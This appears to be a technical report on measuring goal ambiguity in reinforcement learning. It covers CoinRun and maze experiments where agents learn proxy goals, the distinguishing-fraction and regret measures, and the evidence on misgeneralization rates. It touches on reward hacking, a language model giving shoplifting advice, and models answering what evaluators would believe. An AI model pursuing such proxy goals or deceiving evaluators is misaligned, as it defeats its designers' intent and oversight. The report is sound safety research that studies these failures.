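# Measuring how ambiguous the intended goal is in reinforcement learning training

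## What does it mean for training to leave the goal ambiguous?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error: the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The designer chooses the reward to express some goal, but the agent receives it only in the situations that come up in training, and several goals may fit those situations equally well. Goal ambiguity is the extent to which training fails to separate the intended goal from the others. When ambiguity is high, an agent can score perfectly in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and a measure that researchers could use to predict it would be useful. They have proposed quite a few, and most of the evidence on them comes from small games and mazes.

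### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which a character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A generator creates a new level, meaning a course and the objects in it, for each episode. Training levels are drawn from a probability distribution called the training distribution. The levels the agent meets afterwards come from the deployment distribution or, in an experiment, from a test distribution that stands in for it.

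The agent's policy is the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does next; here the rule was a neural network with the pixels of the screen as its input. A reward function gives a number for each step, in CoinRun 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. The return of a policy on a level is the total reward it can expect there over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. For a policy $\pi$, a level $\theta$ and a reward function $R$,

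$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal on a level if no other policy has a higher return there. The notation is that of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, who also use "goal" and "reward function" as two words for one thing. On that usage, an agent pursues a goal when its behaviour does well by the corresponding reward function, whatever may or may not be going on inside the network.

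In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ran straight past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Shah, Varma and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Videos on their web page of the same name show an agent that skips the coin, reaches the end and stays there until the episode times out with no reward.

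The intended goal is "reach the coin", and "go right" is a proxy goal, meaning a different reward function whose pursuit also scores well in training but fails on some other levels. "Go right" is itself only a guess at what the agent learned, because "head for the big wall" fits the training levels too. Langosco and colleagues needed a further test to tell these two apart.

The case is distinctive because the agent kept its skill. Shah and colleagues contrast two ways that a similar agent, trained to visit coloured spheres by following an expert partner, could fail. When they flipped its view of the world upside down, it lost a capability, got stuck and did nothing sensible. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner smoothly around the course and collected repeated penalties. It had kept its capabilities but used them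 in a way nobody wanted, and it scored worse than it would have by wandering at random.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

CoinRun differs from cases where AI systems exploit badly written rewards, because nothing was wrong with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received the reward if and only if it collected the coin, which is what the designers wanted. Shah and colleagues consider the feedback in a case like CoinRun underspecified rather than incorrect, because more than one goal is consistent with it on the training data.

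Langosco and colleagues suggest telling the two problems apart by scoring the agent on the new levels with the reward that trained it. The score is high if the agent is exploiting a badly written reward, even though it doesn't do what its designer wanted, and low if the agent has misgeneralized.

The word "proxy" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In the literature on reward hacking, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes it, the proxy is the flawed reward that the agent optimizes in place of the true one. In work on goal ambiguity, the training reward is the true one, and the proxy is a reward function that nobody wrote down.

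Outside games, it is harder to tell goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward, and the two can occur together. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps the model had learned "be informative" from training questions that were nearly all innocent, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so perhaps the feedback really did favour the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. Measures of goal ambiguity mostly rely on the reward being right on any level one might check, which is a much safer assumption in a coin-collecting game than in a conversation.

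### When two goals have the same best policies

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give ambiguity a formal definition. Their own interest is in training AI systems to answer questions honestly, where "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would believe" earn identical rewards for as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. The definition itself is general. Take an environment, a set $\mathcal{S}$ of training distributions, the training objective $U$ and some other objective $\tilde U$. The environment is ambiguous between the two if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

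$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U],$$

that is, if exactly the same policies are best for both. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. CoinRun with the coin always at the right end is an example, at least to a good approximation, since the best way to the coin and the best way to the end of the level are the same run.

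From this they prove an impossibility result, Lemma 1, under two further conditions. The first is that there is a distribution outside training on which every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very poorly on $U$. The second is that the training method "may output any robustly capable agent", meaning any agent whose policy is optimal on all the training distributions. Under these conditions, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes.

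The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ both in and outside training. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on the training distributions are also optimal for $U$, so the method may output this agent. But on some distribution outside training, the agent does very badly by $U$ while remaining perfectly competent at $\tilde U$.

The lemma depends almost entirely on the condition that the method is indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues explain indifference with the phrase "for all the developers know", so the condition describes the developers' ignorance as much as the algorithm. The lemma's conclusion is stated with "may" and gives no probability, because its assumptions include none.

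Training methods have inductive biases, which make agents more likely to learn some goals than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that give reward more often along the way. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" had fit the training equally well, yet the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. Across their agents, shape tended to count for more than colour. The two experiments used different objects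 and networks and got opposite results, so they don't support a general rule about colour and shape. In both, however, agents clearly favoured some goals over others that the definition treats as equal.

### A fork with 1,000 levels

A smaller example than CoinRun shows another difficulty with the definition. An agent in a forked corridor can see which branch has a coin at its end. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing that branch and 0 for choosing the other, and then the episode ends. Of 1,000 training levels, 980 have the coin on the right and 20 have it on the left. The intended goal is "reach the coin", and the proxy goal is "go right".

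An agent that always goes to the coin has an average return of 1, and one that always goes right has an average return of 0.98. The second agent's regret, the return of the best possible policy minus its own, is 0 on 980 levels and 1 on the remaining 20, or 0.02 on average. If the coin were on the left in half of the deployment levels, that agent's average return would drop to 0.5.

This training distribution is not ambiguous, because going right on the 20 exceptional levels is optimal for the proxy but not for the intended goal, so the two sets of optimal policies differ. It would be ambiguous if the coin were on the right in all 1,000 levels. The definition is binary, so even one exception in a million levels would make the distribution unambiguous, and Lemma 1 would no longer apply.

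Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider policies that come within some small margin of the optimum. In the fork, "go right" falls within a margin of 0.02. An agent that always aims for the coin but fails on one level in fifty also averages 0.98, so we can't tell from the training score alone whether an agent has the wrong goal or sometimes makes mistakes while pursuing the right one.

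An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards are enough, in principle, to identify the right one. In Monster Gridworld, a simple grid game built by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains 1 for every apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, where the monsters were often gone after a while, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, more so than an agent trained on the long episodes. Shah and colleagues point out that training included the information needed to get this right, since the agent was rewarded for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. The agent still learned something in between the two goals. In CoinRun, Langosco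 and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization became gradually rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. A metric therefore has to measure degrees of ambiguity.

### Two reasons why a goal can be hard to pin down

Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning studied the reverse problem, in which an observer watches an agent that behaves optimally and tries to work out its reward function. Usually many reward functions fit the behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divided the causes of this ambiguity into two kinds.

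Representational unidentifiability comes from the way a reward function is written down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward for every state, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Adding a constant is harmless in Amin and Singh's setting because the agent never stops collecting rewards. In a game that ends at the coin, a bonus for each step could teach the agent to delay reaching it. Amin and Singh also put the constant reward function under this heading. It makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out.

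Experimental unidentifiability comes from observing the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh draw a small grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either only x is rewarding, or another square, y, may also be worth a little, and the agent passes through it when doing so adds no steps. Both reward functions produce the same behaviour in the original grid, but not once the walls are moved. In one altered grid, an agent that also values y goes there instead, because x is now too far away. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a small number of well-chosen environments, growing with the logarithm of the number of states, to recover the reward function to any desired precision, except for its scale and zero point, which no experiment can determine and which don't affect behaviour.

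Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, when the agent doesn't encounter situations that separate its goal from the intended one until test time. Amin and Singh's distinction between representational and experimental unidentifiability is useful here too. A reward of 10 for the coin instead of 1 changes only the representation, so a metric shouldn't count it as a new goal. "Go right" and "reach the coin" are different goals, and an ideal observer could tell them apart from a few levels with the coin on the left, but not from another million with the coin on the right. Amin and Singh's observer makes full use of every piece of evidence, whereas a neural network in training may barely respond if only 20 levels in 1,000 have the coin on the left.

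### What to ask of a metric, and when to compute it

A useful metric of goal ambiguity should give different values to forks with 0, 20 and 200 left-hand coins, and the same value to two ways of writing the same reward function. Ideally it would also work without a list of candidate proxies, since the dangerous proxy is likely to be one nobody thought of. Most importantly, agents should in practice learn the wrong goal more often when the metric is higher.

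Checking this requires a definition of "more often". The misgeneralization rate can be the share of test episodes in which an agent pursues the proxy, or the share of trained agents that do so. Suppose that of ten agents, which differ only in their seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the sampling), five always go to the right and five always go to the coin. Suppose ten others each follow the proxy in half of their episodes. Both groups have the same rate per episode, but a designer deploying a single agent would face quite different risks with each group. The definition of failure is also somewhat loose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but not how low a reward must be, and Friedl and colleagues likewise give no number for "very suboptimal". This hardly matters in the fork, where each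 episode scores 0 or 1, but in a game with graded scores, how well a metric seems to predict failure may depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold.

Metrics also differ in when one can compute them. Before training, the designer has only the levels, the reward function and perhaps some candidate proxies. These are enough to count the 20 left-hand coins in the fork, and the designer can still easily add more. But the count doesn't include inductive biases, which Shah and colleagues expect to make one of the possible goals much more likely than the other in practice.

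A second opportunity comes after training similar agents, such as smaller ones or ones with different seeds. Brown and Young allow for this when they ask how to predict an agent's behaviour on unfamiliar levels from its training history and from its own behaviour in training "or that of similar agents". Statistics from similar agents reflect any biases the agents share. Results from the toy mazes can't establish how similar the agents need to be for much larger systems.

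One can also put the trained agent on levels with the coin on the left and watch where it goes. This is the most direct evidence of what the agent learned, but it is available only after training and covers only one agent. Even if that agent goes to the coin every time, the training levels may still have left the goal ambiguous, and an agent trained with a different random seed may go right instead.

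## How is the fraction of levels that separate proxy from goal defined?

A designer who suspects a particular proxy can count the training levels on which pursuing it conflicts with the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this count. In one of their environments, Cheese in the Corner, a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. In most training levels, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The intended goal is "reach the cheese" and the proxy is "reach the corner".

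### When a level separates two goals

Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. A level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level with the cheese in the corner meets this condition, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese.

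A level is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing" if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\not\subseteq\Big\{\pi: V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ge\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\Big\}.$$

If the cheese is at the far end of the maze, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there maximizes the proxy reward but gets no reward under the intended goal. The constant $C$ sets how much intended reward must be lost for the level to count as distinguishing. With $C=0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger $C$, some levels may be neither, because pursuing the proxy loses some intended reward on them but never more than $C$.

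The distinguishing fraction, $\alpha$, is the probability that a level from the training distribution is $C$-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write $\beta$ for the same probability in deployment. They define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as a change from training to deployment in which $\beta > \alpha$ and all other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. They focus mainly on the case where $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1, because the agent then rarely encounters levels that separate the goals during training but almost always does in deployment.

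In the forked corridor, 20 of the 1,000 training levels have the coin on the left, so $\alpha$ is 0.02 for the proxy "go right". If half of the deployment levels have the coin on the left, $\beta$ is 0.5. Any $C$ below 1 gives the same values, because going right loses exactly 1 unit of reward on each of these levels.

### Why the goals aren't interchangeable

Friedl and colleagues require the two goals to have identical sets of best policies, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only that one goal's set contain the other's.

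Walls in the maze can make the two definitions disagree. Suppose that walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese but not the corner. No policy can then get any reward under the intended goal, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that heads for the corner. The level is non-distinguishing, although the two goals have different sets of optimal policies. If the walls instead block the corner but not the cheese, every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that ignores the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. Swapping the labels "intended" and "proxy" would reverse both classifications.

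The one-sided version suits goal misgeneralization better, because the concern there is whether training discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy at the expense of the intended goal. For example, a training distribution might contain only levels with the cheese in the corner and levels with the cheese walled off elsewhere. This distribution isn't ambiguous by Friedl and colleagues' definition, yet an agent that always heads for the corner would get the best possible score on it. The one-sided version correctly gives a distinguishing fraction of 0. Lemma 1 would still hold under this version, because its proof only needs policies that are optimal for the proxy in training to be optimal for the intended goal as well.

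The word "possibly" is needed because a distinguishing level penalizes at least one way of pursuing the proxy, but not necessarily the way a particular agent has learned. For example, when the corner is walled off, nothing the mouse does can affect the proxy's reward, so going straight to the cheese is also optimal for the proxy. An agent that heads for the corner when it can and for the cheese when it can't would lose no reward on such a level, even though the level counts towards $\alpha$. The count can therefore overstate how strongly training discourages the proxy.

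### What a small fraction allows

Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training as a process that may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with rewards scaled so that all returns lie between 0 and 1. They prove (Theorem 1) that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within this tolerance in training is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best deployment return under the intended goal.

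The proof builds such a policy level by level. On each distinguishing level, let the agent do something that is optimal for the proxy but more than $C$ short on the intended goal, which must be possible by definition. On every other level, let it do anything that is optimal for the proxy, which is then optimal for the intended goal too. In training, the agent loses nothing on a share $1-\alpha$ of the levels and at most 1 on each of the others. If $\pi^*$ is a policy that is optimal for $R$ on every level, then

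$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})\;\ge\;V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\alpha\;\ge\;V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\varepsilon,$$

where $V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})$ is the average return over the training distribution $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$. In deployment, the agent loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, so it loses more than $\beta C$ on average. With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0, the result is close to Friedl and colleagues' lemma. Theorem 1 extends it to distributions that are nearly ambiguous.

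In the fork, "go right" averages 0.98, so a tolerance of 0.03 admits it and a tolerance of 0.01 excludes it. But the lower tolerance still admits some bad policies. For example, an agent that could tell the levels apart and went right on only 10 of the 20 exceptional ones would average 0.99.

A large $\alpha$ is no guarantee either, because the theorem has no converse. Suppose every level has its own wallpaper. An agent could then memorize the exceptional levels, however many there were, score a perfect 1 in training, and still move right on every level it had never seen. It would be strange for a neural network to learn this, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how networks generalize, which the theorem doesn't make.

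Theorem 1 shows that a policy exists but doesn't predict that training will find it. Such a prediction would need a value for $\varepsilon$, which nobody has before training. Even after training, we can't tell from one agent's shortfall how far short another run might fall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that longer training should lower $\varepsilon$, but not by how much.

They also state that they characterize the possibility of misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias". One of their experiments suggests that this omission is important. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse should reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach a dish that is usually in the same place as the cheese. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's grid a varying number of times, which changes neither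 the levels nor $\alpha$. With extra copies, agents trained with domain randomization, the standard method of training on levels sampled from a fixed distribution, became significantly more prone to misgeneralize.

### Equal counts and unequal penalties

The distinguishing fraction gives every distinguishing level the same weight, no matter how much reward the agent loses there by following the proxy. In a variant of the fork, the reward is the value of whatever coin the agent collects. The 980 ordinary levels have a gold coin worth 1 on the right and nothing on the left. The 20 exceptional levels have the gold coin on the left. In one version of these levels the right branch is empty, and in another it has a silver coin worth 0.9.

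With $C=0$, both versions have an $\alpha$ of 0.02. An agent that always goes right averages 0.98 with the empty branches and 0.998 with the silver coins, so a tolerance of 0.01 admits it only in the silver-coin version. Theorem 1 doesn't cover that version because $\alpha$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, even though the misgeneralizing policy is well within the tolerance. Raising $C$ to 0.5 doesn't help, since the silver-coin levels would then be neither distinguishing nor non-distinguishing.

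Penalties also vary in Keys and Chests, the third environment in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. The mouse gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The proxy rewards collecting keys for their own sake. With their discount factor of 0.999, a detour for spare keys that delays a chest by 20 steps reduces the discounted reward for that chest by only about 2%. If the detour takes so long that the 128-step episode ends before the mouse reaches the chest, the mouse loses the whole reward for it.

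An alternative is to measure what pursuing the proxy costs over the whole training distribution. Choose a policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy on every level, and define its expected training regret as

$$\rho(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda^{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\pi}V^R(\pi;\theta)-V^R(\tilde\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

The use of $\rho$ as a measure of ambiguity is original to this report. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define regret, but they use it to choose levels for training. Non-distinguishing levels contribute nothing to the average, so with $C=0$ the measure equals $\alpha$ times the average regret of $\tilde\pi$ on the distinguishing levels. A lower value means more ambiguity. In the fork, $\rho$ is 0.02 with the empty branches and 0.002 with the silver coins.

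The advantage of $\rho$ is that it can be compared directly with the tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see which level it is in, a policy's expected regret equals its shortfall from the best achievable average return, so the proxy policy is within the tolerance exactly when $\rho\le\varepsilon$. The proxy policy can lose at most 1 on any level, so $\rho$ is never larger than $\alpha$, which is why $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ is sufficient in Theorem 1 but not necessary. If the agent can't see everything about the level, even the best policy has some regret, and one would have to subtract that regret first.

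However, the measure depends on the choice of $\tilde\pi$, and a proxy can have many optimal policies. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps away by the direct route and 40 by way of the corner. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets no reward, so its regret is about 0.99. If it continues to the cheese, its regret is only about 0.03, due to the delay. Both policies are optimal for the proxy of reaching the corner. To compute $\rho$, the designer therefore has to guess both the proxy and how an agent would behave after satisfying it.

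Theoretical work on inductive bias gives some reason to prefer regret to a count. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealized learner that spreads probability over policies and shifts it as episodes come in. The learner favours low regret but also simplicity. The measure of complexity, called the local learning coefficient and written $\lambda$, is lower when there is more room to vary the network's weights without losing much return. After $n$ episodes, the learner can still prefer a simpler policy with higher regret if

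$$\Delta\lambda>\frac{n}{\ln n}\,\Delta G,$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the better policy and $\Delta G$ is the extra regret of the simpler one. If the better policy has no regret and the simpler one is $\tilde\pi$, then $\Delta G$ is just $\rho$, and $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the inequality at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that "go to the gold coin" is more complex than "go right" by 10 units. The learner would switch to the gold coin after roughly 4,200 episodes with the empty branches and roughly 54,500 with the silver coins, even though $\alpha$ is 0.02 in both. The formula is an approximation for large $n$, and it compares policies that are local minima of the regret. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how closely ordinary training by gradient descent follows their idealized learner. Their experiments, in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner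 walls, are broadly consistent with this switch from a simpler policy to a more complex one. Many agents spent a long time heading for the top-left corner and picking up the cheese if it lay on the way, before they learned to go directly to the cheese.

### Computing the fraction in practice

In these experiments, $\alpha$ is a setting that the researchers choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write two level generators for each environment, one for non-distinguishing levels and one for distinguishing levels, and draw from the second with probability $\alpha$:

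$$\Lambda^{\text{train}}_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{non-dist}}+\alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{dist}}.$$

They vary $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, and add 0 and 1 for comparison.

The generators follow the formal definitions only approximately. For Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing generator puts a wall in each square with probability 25% and places the cheese at random in an open one. The cheese sometimes lands in the corner, and in about 7% of the generator's levels the mouse can't reach it. Neither kind of level separates the goals, so when $\alpha$ is nominally 0.1, the true fraction is a little under 0.093. The non-distinguishing generator puts the cheese out of reach in about 18% of its levels, because a corner is easier to wall off, and the agent learns nothing about either goal from those levels. Among the levels where the mouse can earn a reward, the distinguishing share is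 about 11%. These corrections are small compared with the range of values that Abdel Sadek and colleagues test, but they would matter in a search for an exact threshold.

The symbol $\alpha$ can mean slightly different things in different papers. In Elliott and colleagues' experiments, $\alpha$ is the probability of placing the cheese uniformly at random on a grid of 121 squares. One of those squares is the corner, so the distinguishing fraction is $120\alpha/121$.

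Levels are harder to classify in Keys and Chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a level with 3 keys and 10 chests as non-distinguishing and one with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing, whatever the layout. When keys are scarce, a mouse that seeks keys behaves much like one that seeks chests, but it may still collect a key earlier than it should and lose a little return. With $C=0$, such a level would strictly be distinguishing, so even a nominal $\alpha$ of 0 may include some training signal against the proxy.

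The weighted measure takes more work because it requires the best possible return on every level. A shortest-path algorithm finds this return in the two cheese environments. For Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluate 21,600 possible orders of collection per level. Exact calculation is feasible in a small grid, but in most larger environments a designer would have to estimate the best return.

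Both measures also require somebody to name the proxy. Theorem 1 holds for any proxy, including one that nobody has thought of, but a designer can't count the levels that separate an unknown proxy from the goal. In one variant of Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a small square around the corner. These levels separate the cheese from the corner, so they count towards $\alpha$, but they don't separate "reach the cheese" from "reach the cheese if it is near the corner". Similarly, in the fork example, if a lamp hangs over the coin in all 1,000 levels, $\alpha$ is 0.02 for "go right" and 0 for "go to the lamp".

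## Does that fraction predict how often agents learn the proxy?

Theorem 1 allows agents to learn the proxy when distinguishing levels are rare, but it gives no rate. Measuring the rate requires training agents at several values of $\alpha$ and testing them on levels that separate the two goals. Researchers have done this in CoinRun and three small mazes, and in all four environments misgeneralization became rarer as $\alpha$ rose. Agents needed an $\alpha$ of about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third, so the fraction predicts the direction of the effect within an environment but doesn't give a threshold that applies to other environments.

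### The CoinRun sweep

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported the first sweep in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of Langosco and colleagues' 2022 paper. They trained a series of agents with the coin at a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time and at the far right otherwise. In the test levels, the coin's position was always random.

Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failed episode. They called it a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and an objective failure, or goal misgeneralization, when it reached the end without the coin. Test reward alone would not have distinguished the two, because the agent misses the coin in both.

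The share of test episodes with goal misgeneralization fell sharply as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 2%. Langosco and colleagues call the result at 2% "greatly improved". Abdel Sadek and colleagues, citing the same experiment, make the stronger claim that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization. The original wording is safer, since the paper shows the rates only in a graph, and its text doesn't give their values or the number of agents behind each point. The experiment also included no value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 2%, where most of the change happened, so perhaps 0.1% would have done nearly as well.

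The rates also understate how often an agent is following the proxy, because an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* at $\alpha=0$ and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from dodging monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

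Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own CoinRun replication to check whether the agent was picking it up by accident. The agent earned almost the same reward, so it can't have been using the coin to navigate.

By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that pursues the proxy in every episode would count as misgeneralizing in at most 41% of them. An agent that missed the coin and ran to the end in 4% of episodes might therefore be following the proxy in about a tenth of all episodes. This conversion is only a rough guide to the original sweep, because Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' graph, which used a different baseline.

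### Three mazes with the same training method

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller fractions, down to 0.00001, in Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. With domain randomization, they trained agents for 200 million steps in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests, generating new levels throughout. They then measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels and averaged the results over seeds (eight for Cheese in the Corner).

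Agents misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

These thresholds are based on returns, and an agent can also get a low return because it is bad at mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore made two further measurements. The agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, so they hadn't lost their skill. On distinguishing levels, the agents with low returns scored highly on the proxy reward, which they were not trained on. Keys and Chests has no equally simple proxy reward, so the researchers counted the keys an agent carried. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so an agent with more than three keys is collecting keys it can't use.

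The thresholds are approximate because a batch of 256 levels gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for an agent that succeeds half the time, and the tested values of $\alpha$ are spread over a logarithmic scale. Neither source of error is nearly large enough to turn 1% into 10%.

A middling return can also hide a fairly orderly pattern of failure. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent per setting in 122 copies of a single maze, moving only the cheese. At higher $\alpha$, the agents generally reached the cheese in a larger share of positions, sometimes with blind spots where they still failed. Such an agent is hard to describe as having either the intended goal or the proxy, because it does what the designer wants when the cheese is in some parts of the maze but not in others.

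Adding too many distinguishing levels can also hurt performance. At $\alpha=1$, the Keys and Chests agents did worse on the levels with few keys and many chests, which they had never seen in training.

Suppose a designer measures $\alpha=0.02$ in a new environment. If the environment is like CoinRun or Cheese on a Dish, the agent will probably pursue the intended goal most of the time, but if it is like either of the other two mazes, the agent will probably learn the proxy. The designer can expect doubling the fraction to help but can't tell how large it needs to be. In terms of Theorem 1, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ seems to differ between environments even when the algorithm and the number of steps are the same. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, training in Cheese in the Corner produced a policy that gave up nearly 1% of the available reward, while training in Cheese on a Dish did not.

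Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison across environments since 2025. Brown and Young tested agents from over 100 training pipelines, each on more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but they didn't systematically vary $\alpha$.

### A larger region for the cheese

The CoinRun sweep varied how often the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues also varied how far the reward could move, using a maze where the cheese was originally always in the top-right corner. They let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16.

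They don't define "size". Abdel Sadek and colleagues used square regions of $c\times c$ positions in their restricted variant of Cheese in the Corner, which suggests that size is the side length, but it could also be the number of squares. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any square of a region of size $n$, the fraction of levels with the cheese away from the exact corner is $1-1/n^2$ if size means side length and $1-1/n$ if it means the number of squares. The table ignores walls, which take up some of the squares and would slightly lower the values in the two middle columns.

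| Region size $n$ | $\alpha$ for "go to the exact corner", if size is side length | $\alpha$ for "go to the exact corner", if size is number of squares | $\alpha$ for "get the cheese if it is in the region, otherwise go to the corner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0 |

Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using location as the region grew. If $\alpha$ for the exact corner were a good predictor, location should have stopped mattering almost as soon as the region began to grow. At size 2, the cheese is already away from the corner in roughly half of the levels or more, which is several times the 10% that was enough in Cheese in the Corner.

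The last column suggests an explanation. An agent can learn to head for the top-right region and then look for the cheese. This fails only when the cheese is outside that region, which never happens in training. So the same levels have an $\alpha$ of 0.94 for "go to the corner" and 0 for this slightly different proxy. A designer who had thought only of "go to the corner" and counted the levels carefully would have wrongly concluded that the training distribution was adequate.

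In the variant with $c\times c$ regions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with domain randomization got low returns for every region size. This fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence for it, because the cheese was outside the corner in only a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. The rarity of those levels could explain the low returns just as well as the limited region could.

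Shah and colleagues got a much better result from a similar change to CoinRun. They widened the range of positions the coin could take in all levels, instead of moving it in a few. In one setting, the coin was equally likely to be 80, 90 or 100% of the way along the level, which makes $\alpha$ about two-thirds for the proxy "go to the end". Agents trained this way went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The results were averaged over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes.

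Those CoinRun agents could also have learned the conditional proxy "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, otherwise run to the end". Its $\alpha$ is 0, the same as that of the conditional proxy in the maze, but the agents didn't learn it. We can use $\alpha$ to check whether training penalizes a given proxy, but not to predict which of several unpenalized proxies an agent will learn, if any.

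### Does the cost of the mistake explain the thresholds?

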